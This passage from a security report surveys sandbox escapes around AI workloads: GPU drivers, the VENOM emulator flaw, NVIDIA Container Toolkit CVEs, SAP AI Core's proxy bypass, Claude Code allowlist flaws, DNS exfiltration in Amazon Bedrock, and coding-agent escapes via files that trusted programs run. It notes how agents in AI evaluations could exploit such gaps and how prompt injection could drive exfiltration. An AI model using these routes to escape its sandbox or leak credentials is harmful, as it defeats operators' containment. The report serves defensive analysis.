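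This was a failure of the kernel's interface rather than of a driver, so a computer without a GPU would have been just as vulnerable. The socket code belongs to the core of the kernel, which is also part of the sandbox core. The GPU process has to reach the graphics driver to do its job, but no renderer needed the faulty socket feature. Renderers could reach it anyway because Linux offered this rare feature through the same calls as a common one, and Chrome's filter allowed or refused those calls as a whole.

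The researcher lists three earlier cases in which Chrome exposed an obscure feature by allowing a common system call. The cases involved a way for programs to wait for each other, an option for large blocks of memory that mainly databases use, and a special kind of pipe for notifications from the kernel. In his experience, such features often have more bugs than the ones the filter was meant to allow.

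Linux's developers fixed the flaw, and Chrome now blocks renderers from sending out-of-band messages. As with shill's proxy, this block removed nothing that anyone used. The flaw affected Linux 6.9 and later, and an attacker would first have needed to take control of the renderer through another flaw.

### Defences and their limits

Confining the GPU process more tightly adds steps to an attack. The attackers who exploited the Adreno library also needed a flaw in the kernel driver, because controlling the GPU process did not give them full control of the phone. But the process must still have access to that driver, and on some systems its confinement is still weak. The abstract of a conference talk, *Attacking Browsers via WebGPU*, describes shader compilation as "only weakly sandboxed if at all", depending on the platform. The speakers built a specialised fuzzer and found memory errors in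 compilers for Mali, DirectX and Mesa, an open-source collection of graphics drivers. They could reach many of these errors from Chrome.

Validation keeps malformed commands away from the drivers, and it has worked fairly well in Dawn. tiszka and colleagues found no easy vulnerabilities there and credited the work WebGPU's developers had put into checking input. Dawn also avoids an old problem with the command buffer. If the GPU process checks a command in shared memory and then reads it again to carry it out, a compromised renderer can change it in between, so Chrome now copies WebGPU commands into private memory before checking them.

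Validation can miss bugs because ANGLE and Tint check a shader in one form and the driver compiles it in another, so a shader can pass the check and still trigger a bug further down. The checking code is also large and complex, and it can have bugs of its own, such as CVE-2026-5281 in Dawn. Fuzzing can find such errors, but some of them appear only when several processes and a physical GPU are involved. According to Chromium's *GPU Command Buffer*, the project's main fuzzing system runs this code in a single process and replaces or leaves out some features. Even so, new fuzzers found another serious bug in a small area that older ones already covered.

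A filter can also block driver requests that the browser never makes, such as some used for debugging or special hardware features. This would have stopped the socket attack, because the dangerous request was unnecessary. It would have done little against the i915 flaw, because the GPU process has to submit commands to the driver. A Linux system-call filter can check the numbers passed in a call but not the data they point to, so it can't distinguish a normal batch of commands from one built to overflow a counter.

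Memory-safe programming languages prevent most use-after-free errors and out-of-bounds writes. Memory corruption made up about 35% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025, so the potential gain is large. Rewriting Dawn or ANGLE in such a language would not change the drivers from hardware makers, who also supply the code that gives containers access to a GPU. Even if SwiftShader's compiler were free of memory errors, it could still produce machine code that reserves too little memory, because the language's checks apply only to the compiler and not to the machine code it generates.

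Google can update Chrome within days, but fixes for hardware makers' graphics code take longer to reach users. This delay gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw, as tiszka and colleagues note. They also warn that user-mode drivers could become too complex for anyone to defend. Where Google lacks access to a driver's source code, they consider more fuzzing the only practical way to reduce the risk at scale.

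## Virtual devices and GPU toolkits in virtual machines and containers

The flaws in Linux's sockets and Intel's graphics driver gave attackers control of the kernel that enforced the browser's sandbox. A virtual machine confines even an attacker who controls its kernel, but a program on the host has to imitate its disks and network card. Containers can use the host's real devices, but a program on the host has to connect each container to them. An attacker can escape through either program even when the isolation around the virtual machine or container works as designed.

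### How a hypervisor imitates hardware

An operating system controls a device by writing numbers to the device's assigned addresses and reading the replies. In a virtual machine, there is often no real device at those addresses. When the guest writes to one of them, the processor pauses the guest and gives control to the hypervisor, which passes the number to an emulator. The emulator updates its in-memory model of the device, does any real work the command requires and lets the guest continue. The guest's drivers need no changes because the replies look like those of real hardware.

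On Linux the hypervisor is often KVM, a part of the kernel that uses processor features to isolate guests from each other and from the host. KVM belongs to the sandbox core. The virtual devices are supporting components, often supplied by QEMU, an open-source program that runs on the host. QEMU has to interpret whatever the guest sends to a device, so a memory error in QEMU can let the guest run code on the host.

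### VENOM, a flaw in a virtual floppy drive

In 2015 Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike found such an error in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller. The company named it VENOM (CVE-2015-3456). Geffner published the details in CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details* after vendors released fixes on 13 May.

A floppy controller receives each command as a series of bytes. The first byte identifies the command and the rest are its parameters. QEMU stored the bytes in a 512-byte buffer and used a counter to track where the next one should go. Once all the parameters had arrived, QEMU ran that command's function, which was supposed to reset the counter to zero.

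The code that stored the bytes never checked whether the counter had passed 512, so it was safe only if all 32 command functions reset the counter in time. Thirty did so immediately. One waited 20 milliseconds, during which the guest could keep writing, and another could finish without resetting the counter at all. In both cases the guest could write data of its choice past the end of the buffer, whereas the c-ares flaw had allowed only a single byte.

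The design was flawed because the code that stored the bytes relied on 32 command functions to behave correctly. A limit in that code would have protected the buffer whatever those functions did.

### Why guests without a floppy drive were exposed

Hardly anyone used floppy disks in 2015, but many virtual machines included a floppy disk controller by default. Lemos (2015), in *VENOM Driver Flaw Puts Cloud Services, Virtualized Servers at Risk*, reported that on many platforms an unrelated bug kept the controller active after an administrator had disabled the drive, which left the machine exposed.

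Xen, another widely used hypervisor, had the same problem. *Xen Security Advisory 133 (CVE-2015-3456)*, a message to a CentOS Linux mailing list (George, 2015), reports that Xen tried to disable the floppy drive by default but that QEMU left enough of it working for the attack. An administrator reading the configuration would have seen no floppy drive, although the guest could still send commands to the controller.

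An attacker needed administrator rights inside the guest, according to Red Hat's *VENOM*. This requirement protects a company's server if the attacker has only taken over an ordinary account on it. It offers little protection in a public cloud, where customers normally administer their own virtual machines, or in an AI evaluation that gives the agent full control of its machine.

Experts disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Dmitri Alperovitch, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told Lemos that it was "such a big deal" because an attacker could rent a virtual machine, take over the host and then control every other guest on it. Adam Kujawa of the security company Malwarebytes thought it could do far less damage than Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in software used by a large share of web servers, because fewer systems were vulnerable and their owners were patching them quickly. Both could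 be right, since Alperovitch was describing the damage on one host and Kujawa the number of hosts at risk. Red Hat knew of no available exploit when it published its advice.

### Confining the emulator

A successful attack gave the guest the privileges of the QEMU process, which some systems had already restricted. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) explains that the usual management software on Ubuntu ran QEMU under a separate user account and applied a profile from AppArmor, a Linux security feature that limits which files and functions a program can use. An attacker who took over QEMU there still had to get past both restrictions.

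Xen offered a stronger option, the stubdomain, which is a small service virtual machine that runs the emulator for a guest. An attacker could then take over only the service machine, according to the Xen Project's *Privilege escalation via emulated floppy disk drive* (2015). But stubdomains were not the default and worked only with an older version of QEMU. Guests that used Xen's paravirtualised mode, in which the guest's kernel cooperates with the hypervisor instead of relying on emulated PC hardware, were not vulnerable.

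The Xen Project also restricted how cloud companies could protect themselves before the public announcement. Companies on its advance-notice list could install the corrected code, but they could not switch public cloud systems to stubdomains, because customers might have noticed the change from inside their virtual machines and guessed that something was wrong with the emulator.

Two months later Xen announced a similar flaw, CVE-2015-5154, in QEMU's virtual CD-ROM drive. It also let a guest take over the QEMU process, and systems with stubdomains were again exempt, according to The Register's *Xen reports new guest-host escape, this time through CD-ROMs* (2015). Confining the emulator limited the damage from both flaws, whereas the fix to the floppy controller addressed only the first.

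### Firecracker's short list of devices

Amazon Web Services went further and replaced QEMU with Firecracker, which it released in 2018. Firecracker uses KVM to run very small virtual machines. Amazon built it for Lambda, which runs short pieces of customers' code, and also uses it in its container service, Fargate. The paper *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that leaves out whatever these services don't need.

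Firecracker imitates network cards, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. It has no floppy drive, CD-ROM drive, USB, sound or video. The keyboard controller takes fewer than 50 lines of code, the serial port about 250 and the disk about 1,400. The developers chose to give guests a simple disk that reads and writes numbered blocks instead of direct access to the host's file system. File systems are large and complex, so this choice keeps much of the host's kernel code out of the guest's reach.

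| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | More than 1.4 million | About 50,000 |
| Imitated devices | More than 40 | Network, disk, serial port, part of a keyboard controller |
| Host system calls | Can require up to 270 | Filter allows 24 |

The line counts somewhat exaggerate the difference in risk, because QEMU supports many kinds of machine and each guest can reach only part of its code. VENOM was in code that guests could reach even if they didn't need it, and Firecracker removes this kind of exposure. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. That finding is about kernels, but it suggests why removing rarely used features may improve security more than the number of deleted lines implies.

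Amazon wrote Firecracker in Rust, a memory-safe language. In ordinary Rust code, an attempt to write past the end of a buffer stops the program before it changes neighbouring memory. A bug like VENOM would therefore probably crash one virtual machine without giving the guest control of the host.

The developers still planned for a guest taking over Firecracker. Each virtual machine has its own Firecracker process, and a tool called the jailer confines that process before the guest starts. It gives the process a nearly empty file system, removes its privileges and applies the system-call filter. An attacker who escaped the guest would be in a second sandbox, much like someone who took over QEMU on Ubuntu, but would have fewer system calls available.

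Firecracker's trusted computing base remains large. It includes KVM, with about 120,000 lines of code, and the Linux components that handle disk and network traffic. Agache and colleagues accepted this because the Linux components were already proven at scale and would have taken a long time to rewrite.

Firecracker's small feature set also limits what it can run. It could not start Windows without major changes. Its developers began with code from Chrome OS's virtual machine software and removed drivers, including the one for GPUs. Programs that need only a processor, a disk and a network can run without that driver, but AI models usually need GPUs.

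### How containers get access to GPUs

Companies that run AI models for customers often use containers. The GPU's kernel driver runs on the host, and a program in a container needs access to the GPU and to libraries that match the driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides both. The cloud security company Wiz calls it the industry standard and says that many AI platforms and ready-made cloud machines come with it installed.

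According to Wiz, the toolkit becomes the default runtime when installed alongside Docker, a common program for managing containers. It then gives each container a hook, a program that the runtime calls at a set point during start-up. The hook runs on the host and attaches the GPU's device files and libraries to the container.

The hook needs high privileges because it works with the host's devices and files. It also handles files from the container image, the package of files and settings from which a container starts. Many of the restrictions that will confine the container are not yet active when the hook runs. A malicious image can therefore attack the host before any program in the container starts.

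This matters a great deal in shared AI clouds. Wiz studied providers including Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, and found that they tended to run different customers' models and training jobs in containers on shared machines, sometimes on the same GPU. Its researchers had planned to test whether the GPU itself leaked data between customers, but turned to the toolkit when they saw how much a container image could influence it.

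### CVE-2024-0132, a file check that went out of date

The first flaw involved libraries that help programs work with different versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computation on GPUs. A container image could contain its own copies of these libraries, and the toolkit mounted them where programs would look for them.

The toolkit first searched the image for these libraries, found the full path to each one and checked that it stayed inside the container's file system. It saved the paths and later used them to attach the files one by one. But the image's author controlled the file system and could arrange for it to change after the check and before the files were attached, so that a saved path led to the host's files.

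This was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the toolkit saved only the names of the files, and the files behind those names could still change. Chrome guards against the same mistake by making private copies of WebGPU commands. The toolkit was also a confused deputy, because it used its own authority over the host to open a path that the image had supplied. Hardy's capabilities would probably have prevented this, since a reference to a particular file still leads to that file after someone changes what its name points to.

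The attack gave the container read access to all the host's files. Linux lets programs send messages through a socket even on a read-only file system, and one of the host's sockets accepted commands for the container manager. Wiz used that socket to start a new container with full privileges and took control of the host.

Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September. The flaw scored 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover*. Amazon's managed container service was among the affected products, and Wiz (2024) reported that Amazon had released corrected versions by 2 October.

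NVIDIA's security team then discovered that the fix was incomplete. NVIDIA disclosed the remaining flaw as CVE-2025-23359 in February 2025. The new fix stopped the toolkit from attaching the image's CUDA libraries by default, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) records. NVIDIA warned that some applications might stop working and included a setting to restore the old behaviour, but advised against using it because it would also bring back the flaw.

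Wiz also confirmed that the original attack affected gVisor, a Google sandbox that handles most of a container's system calls itself to keep the container away from the host's kernel. The toolkit's host program attached files before gVisor could confine anything, so gVisor's stronger isolation did not block the first step. The method of taking over the host through the socket had to be changed to work on some Linux systems.

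### CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the restored feature

Some users needed the CUDA feature that NVIDIA had turned off. NVIDIA restored it through a new hook in the next version, 1.17.5, according to its *Release Notes*. Wiz soon found a second way to take over the host and traced the exposure to this hook.

The new flaw involved environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. An image can define them for the programs in its container. Under the common container standard, some kinds of hook start with a clean set of variables, but the kind NVIDIA used for the restored feature inherits the image's variables by default. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library. A malicious image could set this variable and supply the library, and the hook would run the library's code as root on the host.

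The container runtime followed the standard, but the toolkit's developers failed to account for the inherited variables. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) describes the error as a failure to restrict environment variables before the hook starts. The attack needed no memory corruption, so a memory-safe language would not have prevented it. It was also much simpler than the first attack, as Wiz needed only three lines to define the malicious image.

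| Flaw | Severity score | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |

NVIDIA's toolkit can also use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to describe which devices a container should receive. CDI bypassed the code behind the first two flaws, so installations that used it were safe from both. In versions before 1.17.5, however, the third flaw affected only installations that used CDI, according to Wiz. Switching to CDI had been a good defence in 2024, but it was still necessary to check what the new code accepted from an image.

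Wiz demonstrated the third flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition, and NVIDIA published its fix on 15 July. Users who could not update immediately could turn off the new hook. The GPU Operator installs the toolkit across a cluster of machines. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of the Operator as affected, but a notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, lists it as the corrected version.

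### How many systems were at risk

Security Affairs' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host* reports that Wiz put the share of cloud environments affected by the 2024 flaw at 33%, using data from more than 100,000 public cloud environments. Wiz gave the figure as "over 35%" in the headline of its own announcement. For the 2025 flaw, TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* reports a Wiz estimate of 37%.

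These percentages measure how widely companies used the toolkit, but they overstate how many companies outsiders could attack, because an attacker has to get a malicious image onto the host to use either flaw. A company that builds all its own images is at much less risk than a cloud provider that accepts them from customers. Wiz advised companies to prioritise machines that run images from untrusted sources. Wiz sells tools for finding vulnerable systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

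However, Wiz found that the 2024 flaw worked at several cloud providers, and in some cases it allowed full control of a cluster that served multiple customers. According to the vulnerability record reproduced by GCVE, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew in April 2025 of a working demonstration of the February 2025 flaw, but did not list it as exploited in attacks.

In most AI evaluations, the laboratory chooses the image, and the agent can run commands only after the container has started. From there, the agent could not have used either flaw without another step, such as getting the host to start a container from an image it had altered. An evaluation that lets agents build and launch their own GPU containers would give them that opportunity.

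### What a virtual machine around the container would change

After both discoveries, Wiz recommended that companies add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, rather than rely on containers alone. If each customer's containers had run in a separate virtual machine, either flaw would have given the attacker root access to that virtual machine only. To reach another customer on the same hardware, the attacker would have needed another flaw, for example in the hypervisor or an emulated device.

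Amazon used this arrangement in Lambda before it built Firecracker. Containers separated each customer's functions from one another, and virtual machines separated the customers. Code that escaped a container could reach the same customer's other functions, but not another customer's.

The virtual machine would not have stopped the escape from the container. The attacker could still have read the files of any other container in the same virtual machine, along with any passwords or keys stored there. Wiz describes how an attacker could use secrets on the host to reach a cloud provider's control systems. The attacker could use any such secrets stored in the virtual machine, as well as its permitted network connections, without attacking the hypervisor.

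A virtual machine also needs its own access to the GPU. The host can assign it a whole GPU, which prevents other customers from sharing that GPU, or use additional software to divide one GPU among several machines. That software is another supporting component, and all the guests that share the GPU depend on it.

Many AI evaluations can avoid this problem because the agent's commands usually run on a different machine from the model, and that machine needs a GPU only if the task does. For other tasks, a laboratory can leave out the toolkit and use a small virtual machine like Firecracker's. OpenAI moved towards small virtual machines after its 2026 incident. NVIDIA has since deprecated the toolkit's older mode, which contained the 2024 flaw, and no longer uses it by default. But when a task needs a GPU, the host must still run a privileged program to set up the container, and that program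 must treat every file and setting in the image as untrusted.

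## Network filters and host tools around AI workloads: SAP AI Core, Claude Code and others

AI jobs and coding agents usually need some network access, which operators often control by sending traffic through a filter. Coding agents also share files with other programs on a developer's computer. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found several ways to escape through these filters and programs. The container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox itself usually kept working.

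### The user ID that SAP's filter exempted

SAP AI Core is a cloud service from the software company SAP for training and running AI models. Wiz signed up as an ordinary customer to find out whether one customer could reach another's data. Wiz's *SAPwned* explains that the researchers needed no flaw to run their own code, because the service exists to run customers' code.

SAP AI Core used Kubernetes, a program for starting and managing containers. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and the containers in a pod share a network connection. Each customer's pod contained a second container running a proxy called Istio. Firewall rules sent the customer's traffic to this proxy, which blocked so much of it that Wiz could not scan SAP's internal network.

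The firewall rules skipped all traffic from the user ID under which Istio ran. Otherwise, they would have sent the proxy's own outgoing traffic back to the proxy in a loop.

Customers could choose the user ID for their jobs. SAP's admission controller, a program that checks a job's settings before Kubernetes starts it, blocked jobs from running as root but allowed every other user ID, including Istio's. Wiz ran its job under Istio's ID, so the firewall rules no longer applied to it.

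The mistake was to let the confined program choose the user ID that the filter used to recognise its own traffic. Neither the firewall rules nor the admission controller was faulty by itself. The rules depended on the proxy being the only program with that ID, and the controller treated the ID as harmless because it gave no special rights on the machine.

The network layout also mattered. In CyberBinGym, the agent's container has no external connection, so the agent would gain nothing by using the proxy's user ID. SAP's pods did have one, and only a rule inside the pod diverted the traffic. SAP's arrangement would be weaker still in an evaluation that gives an agent root access in its container, because root can normally switch to any user ID without going through an admission controller.

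### What SAP's internal services gave away

The admission controller had also failed to block a second setting, which let a customer's container see the processes in the proxy's container. Wiz used this setting to obtain Istio's configuration and an access token for the central server that manages the proxies. The researchers then used that server's records to find other services on the internal network, several of which required no password.

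| Internal service | Purpose | What Wiz obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Loki | Collecting logs | Keys to stored logs from SAP's services and customers' pods |
| Six shared file systems | Storing files | Customers' code and training data |
| Tiller, by reading | Installing software on the cluster | Passwords for SAP's stores of container images and software builds |
| Tiller, by writing | Installing software on the cluster | Administrator rights over the whole cluster |

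With administrator rights, an attacker could have read or changed other customers' models and data. They could also have taken the credentials customers had stored for outside services such as Amazon's cloud. Wiz confirmed this by retrieving the credentials from its own account. The passwords for the image stores allowed writing as well as reading, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in software SAP would later run.

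Wiz concluded that stronger protection on the internal services could have turned a complete takeover into a minor incident. The sequence of the attack supports this, since getting past Istio gave the researchers only network access. They got the data and credentials from services that accepted requests from anyone who could reach them.

Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the exposed credentials on 16 February, but Wiz got past the fix twelve days later using two new flaws. SAP had corrected everything by 15 May, and Wiz published the research on 17 July. According to Wiz, no customer data was compromised.

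### Claude Code and the empty allowlist

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a developer's computer. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that Claude Code confines these commands with Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, two tools that restrict what a process can do without putting it in a virtual machine. A confined command can reach the internet only through a proxy on the host, which checks the requested site against the user's allowlist.

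This filter is especially important against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. A coding agent reads web pages, documentation and other people's code, any of which could contain instructions to collect passwords and send them elsewhere. The filter is meant to block the transfer even if the agent follows the instructions.

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, examined the library behind this sandbox, Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. According to the documentation, an empty allowlist meant no network access, but the code turned on the filter only if the list contained at least one site.

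| Allowlist setting | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| No list | Allow everything | Allow everything |
| Empty list | Block everything | Allow everything |
| One site | Allow that site only | Allow that site only |

The code treated an empty list, which permits nothing, the same as a missing list, which means the user has set no policy. Users who asked for the strictest setting therefore got no network restriction.

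Anthropic fixed the flaw on 26 November 2025. The official description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), covers versions of Sandbox Runtime before 0.0.16 and gives a severity score of 1.8 out of 10. Lyons (2026), in The Register article *Even Claude agrees*, credits Guan with reporting the flaw and describing it publicly in December 2025, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* attributes the discovery to a different researcher.

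### A host name that two programs read differently

Guan also reported a flaw in how the proxy checked host names. A user could put a wildcard in the allowlist to permit every host name ending in, for example, google.com. The proxy compared the end of each requested name with that pattern.

An attacker could request a hostname made up of their own domain followed by a zero byte and an approved domain. The filter checked the whole name, found the approved ending and allowed the connection. The operating system followed a convention from the C programming language and treated the zero byte as the end of the name, so it connected to the attacker's domain.

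The request reached the proxy through SOCKS5, a protocol programs use to ask a proxy for a connection. SOCKS5 gives the length of a host name before the name, so the name can contain a zero byte without ending there. As in the c-ares bug, two pieces of code read the same name differently, but here the result was a connection to the wrong destination instead of damaged memory.

A filter can prevent this by refusing names that contain characters no normal host name uses. More generally, the program that connects should use the exact string the filter approved. Otherwise the connection can go to a destination the filter didn't check.

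According to Lyons, malicious code could use the flaw to send out anything the sandbox could reach, including cloud and GitHub credentials. Guan had already shown that attackers could hijack coding agents with GitHub comments. An attacker could have combined the two, using a comment to run code in the sandbox and the host name to send out the stolen data.

The first flaw exposed users with an empty list, and Guan described the second as a danger to users with a wildcard in theirs. Based on these descriptions, a user who listed only complete host names would have avoided both.

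### The dispute over silent fixes

| | Empty allowlist | Zero byte in a host name |
|---|---|---|
| Present in Claude Code from | 20 October 2025 | 20 October 2025 |
| Fixed | 26 November 2025 | 31 March 2026, in version 2.1.88, according to Anthropic |
| Public notice | CVE for the library only | Public code change, but no CVE |

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own security team had found the second flaw before Guan reported it. Anthropic published the corrected code on 27 March 2026 and released it in Claude Code four days later. Guan submitted his report on 3 April, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate. Guan gives 2.1.90 as the first safe version, but he told Lyons that he did not dispute Anthropic's timeline.

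Guan complained that Anthropic had not told users. Anthropic issued no advisory or CVE for the second flaw and didn't mention it in the release notes. For the first flaw, Guan asked for a CVE that named Claude Code, but Anthropic refused because the root cause was in the library. Guan objected that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists.

Anthropic pointed out that anyone could view the code change, but users would have had to know to look for it. An update also can't protect credentials that have already leaked, so users whose credentials the agent could have reached needed to know about the flaw to decide whether to replace them. Guan advised treating the whole period as a "potential exfiltration event", though he did not claim to know of any theft.

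Guan also argued that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users with a broken sandbox believe they are protected. This seems too strong as a general rule. The filter still blocked ordinary requests to sites outside a wildcard list, so it could stop an agent that contacted the wrong site by mistake. His argument is more convincing for users who left valuable credentials within the agent's reach because they trusted the filter.

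### Allowlists that callers could override or outsiders could use

In July 2026 the security company Armadin described a way around the allowlist in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, which works in a full virtual machine. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that the problem was in the Windows version, where a host service passes commands to the virtual machine.

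Cowork normally created a new user with few rights for each command. A program calling the service could use an option for resuming earlier work to skip this step and run its command as any existing user, including root. As at SAP, the restricted party could choose its own identity. The program could also replace the allowlist for that command with a wildcard that matched every site.

Anthropic did not consider this a security issue because an attacker would already have to be running code on the user's computer. That objection is reasonable, since the virtual machine is there mainly to protect the computer from the agent, and Armadin's attack started on the computer. But it doesn't address the researchers' other concern, that security software might not see what happens inside virtual machines on ordinary users' computers.

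An allowlist can also fail even if nobody changes it. Willison writes that Anthropic's account of its sandboxes, published in May 2026, included a risk the company had missed, in which data could leave through its file storage service, which the agents were allowed to contact. Many customers can use such a service under the same host name, so checking only the name doesn't reveal whose account is receiving a file.

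### Name lookups in Amazon's isolated mode

A program can send information out even if every connection it tries to open fails. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) demonstrated this on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a group of cloud services for AI agents. Its Code Interpreter service runs code that an agent writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Each session runs in a Firecracker virtual machine, which BeyondTrust praised for its strong isolation.

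Customers could choose between several network modes. Amazon had advertised one of them, Sandbox mode, as offering "complete isolation with no external access". In BeyondTrust's first test, code in this mode tried to open a web page on a domain the researchers controlled. The connection appeared to fail, but the researchers' server received the request to look up the domain's name.

DNS lookups can carry data in both directions:

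1. The confined program asks the cloud's name resolver for the address of a site under the attacker's domain. It includes the data it wants to send as part of the site's name.
2. The resolver doesn't know the address, so it asks the server responsible for that domain, which the attacker runs.
3. The attacker reads the data in the name and returns an address. The numbers in the address can contain instructions for the program.

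The program contacts only the resolver, never the attacker's server, and the resolver forwards the query as it would for any other name. This is a transitive path through a component that has no bug. A test that only checked whether connections failed would have missed it.

The channel is slow because each part of a domain name between two dots can have at most 63 characters. BeyondTrust sent up to 60 characters of encoded text per lookup, or about 45 bytes of data. At that rate, a password or an access key fits in one or two lookups, but a one-megabyte file would need more than 22,000, and an operator watching DNS traffic would have a good chance of noticing that many.

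BeyondTrust used the channel to run commands interactively and to copy fake customer records out of Amazon's S3 storage service. The data a real attacker could have stolen depended on the permissions the customer had given Code Interpreter. The default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read everything in the account's S3 storage and all the passwords and keys in its secrets manager.

An attacker would first have needed to get code into the interpreter. They could have done this through prompt injection, for example with instructions hidden in a spreadsheet, or by compromising one of the more than 270 third-party software packages that came with the service.

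Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same gap. A summary of its work, *Cracks in the Bedrock*, describes a second problem in AgentCore Runtime, the part of the service that runs the agents. Runtime's virtual machines could get temporary credentials from a local metadata service that did not require a session token. An attacker who found an SSRF flaw in an agent could therefore make the agent fetch its own credentials. Requiring a token makes this harder because the attacker must control more of the request than its address.

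### Amazon's reply and its later fix

BeyondTrust reported the DNS problem on 1 September 2025, and Amazon reproduced it three days later. Amazon released a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it "due to other factors" and said it was working on a more robust one. On 23 December it told the researchers that it would change the documentation instead. Amazon's new documentation described Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access".

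Amazon said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". Sandbox mode was meant to give programs access to S3, which they needed name lookups to find. Amazon recommended that anyone who wanted complete isolation use VPC mode, in which customers configure a private network themselves.

This explains why Amazon allowed some lookups but not why it allowed lookups of arbitrary domains, since a resolver that answered only for the names S3 uses should have been enough. Amazon also scored the problem 7.5 out of 10 for severity, which is high for intended behaviour. Customers who set up their systems before the documentation changed had good reason to believe that Sandbox mode blocked all outside communication.

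Amazon closed the channel in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its research. BeyondTrust confirmed that attackers could no longer use DNS to take data out of Sandbox mode.

VPC mode doesn't solve the problem by itself either. BeyondTrust advised customers who use it to set up a DNS firewall, which blocks lookups of unapproved domains. Such filters can fail too, as one did during an OpenAI training run in September 2026. It is safer to give the sandbox no resolver and have the proxy look up a name only after checking it against the allowlist.

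### Files that a trusted program runs later

Coding agents need to change files, so their sandboxes usually let them write in the workspace, the folder that holds the current project, and protect the rest of the computer. But other programs on the computer also read the workspace, and some run what they find there.

In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven findings about four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in most cases the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load, and that it hardly ever had to break the sandbox directly.

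One example involved Python virtual environments, which are folders that give a project its own copy of the Python interpreter and its own packages. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3*, explains that Cursor's macOS sandbox protected files outside the workspace fairly well but treated everything inside it as harmless data. Cursor's Python extension ran outside the sandbox and started each project's interpreter to gather information about it. The sandbox let the agent change that interpreter, and the extension then ran the changed version with the user's full rights.

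Cursor's extension used the user's authority to run a program that the agent had supplied. This made it a confused deputy, like the start-up job that helped the Chrome OS attack survive a restart.

| Product | How the agent could get out | Response listed by Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent could change | Fixed |
| Cursor | The sandbox protected Git's settings by folder name, but Git accepts other names | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
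| Cursor | Cursor ran commands from a settings file that the agent could write | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent could write | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox allowed every action that it did not specifically forbid | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex CLI | The tool approved a Git command by its name and ignored its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a reward |
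| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker, which ran outside the sandbox | Fixed |

Git, which appears twice in the table, is a program that records the history of a software project. It can also run helper programs named in its settings, so anyone who controls the settings can run code. Cursor's developers evidently recognised this danger, since they protected the usual settings folder. But their rule depended on the folder's name, and Git can keep its settings elsewhere.

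The last two findings in the table didn't depend on a file that another program ran later. Codex approved one Git command without asking the user because the command's name suggested that it only displayed information, but with certain options it could write files or start other programs. In the Docker case, the agent could use a socket to make a more powerful program do things the agent could not do itself. Wiz had used a similar socket to take over the host after exploiting NVIDIA's toolkit.

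A related flaw affected Claude Code's file editor, which runs outside the sandbox Anthropic uses to restrict the agent's commands and has wider access than they do. A developer writing as rulestack (2026), in *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect*, reports that sandboxed code on macOS could make the editor change a file outside the workspace.

### Why vendors disagreed about the severity

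Google praised the quality of Pillar's two Antigravity reports and accepted that they described valid security vulnerabilities, but lowered the vulnerabilities' severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project that contained hidden instructions for the agent. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* contrasts this response with the fixes that other vendors released.

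Cohen and colleagues consider such attacks more realistic. Coding agents routinely read documentation, bug reports and code from strangers, and often run on computers that hold passwords and keys to important systems. Pillar has a commercial interest in this view because it sells a product that monitors what other programs do with agents' files. But developers often open projects they didn't write, so Google's condition is not rare.

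OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the same kind of risk as a known limit of the sandbox's design. Codex can change files in the workspace, but not Git's usual settings folder or its own configuration. The agent could still put malicious code in a locally installed package, such as a code formatter. If the user's editor runs that formatter on every save, the next save would run the malicious code outside the sandbox.

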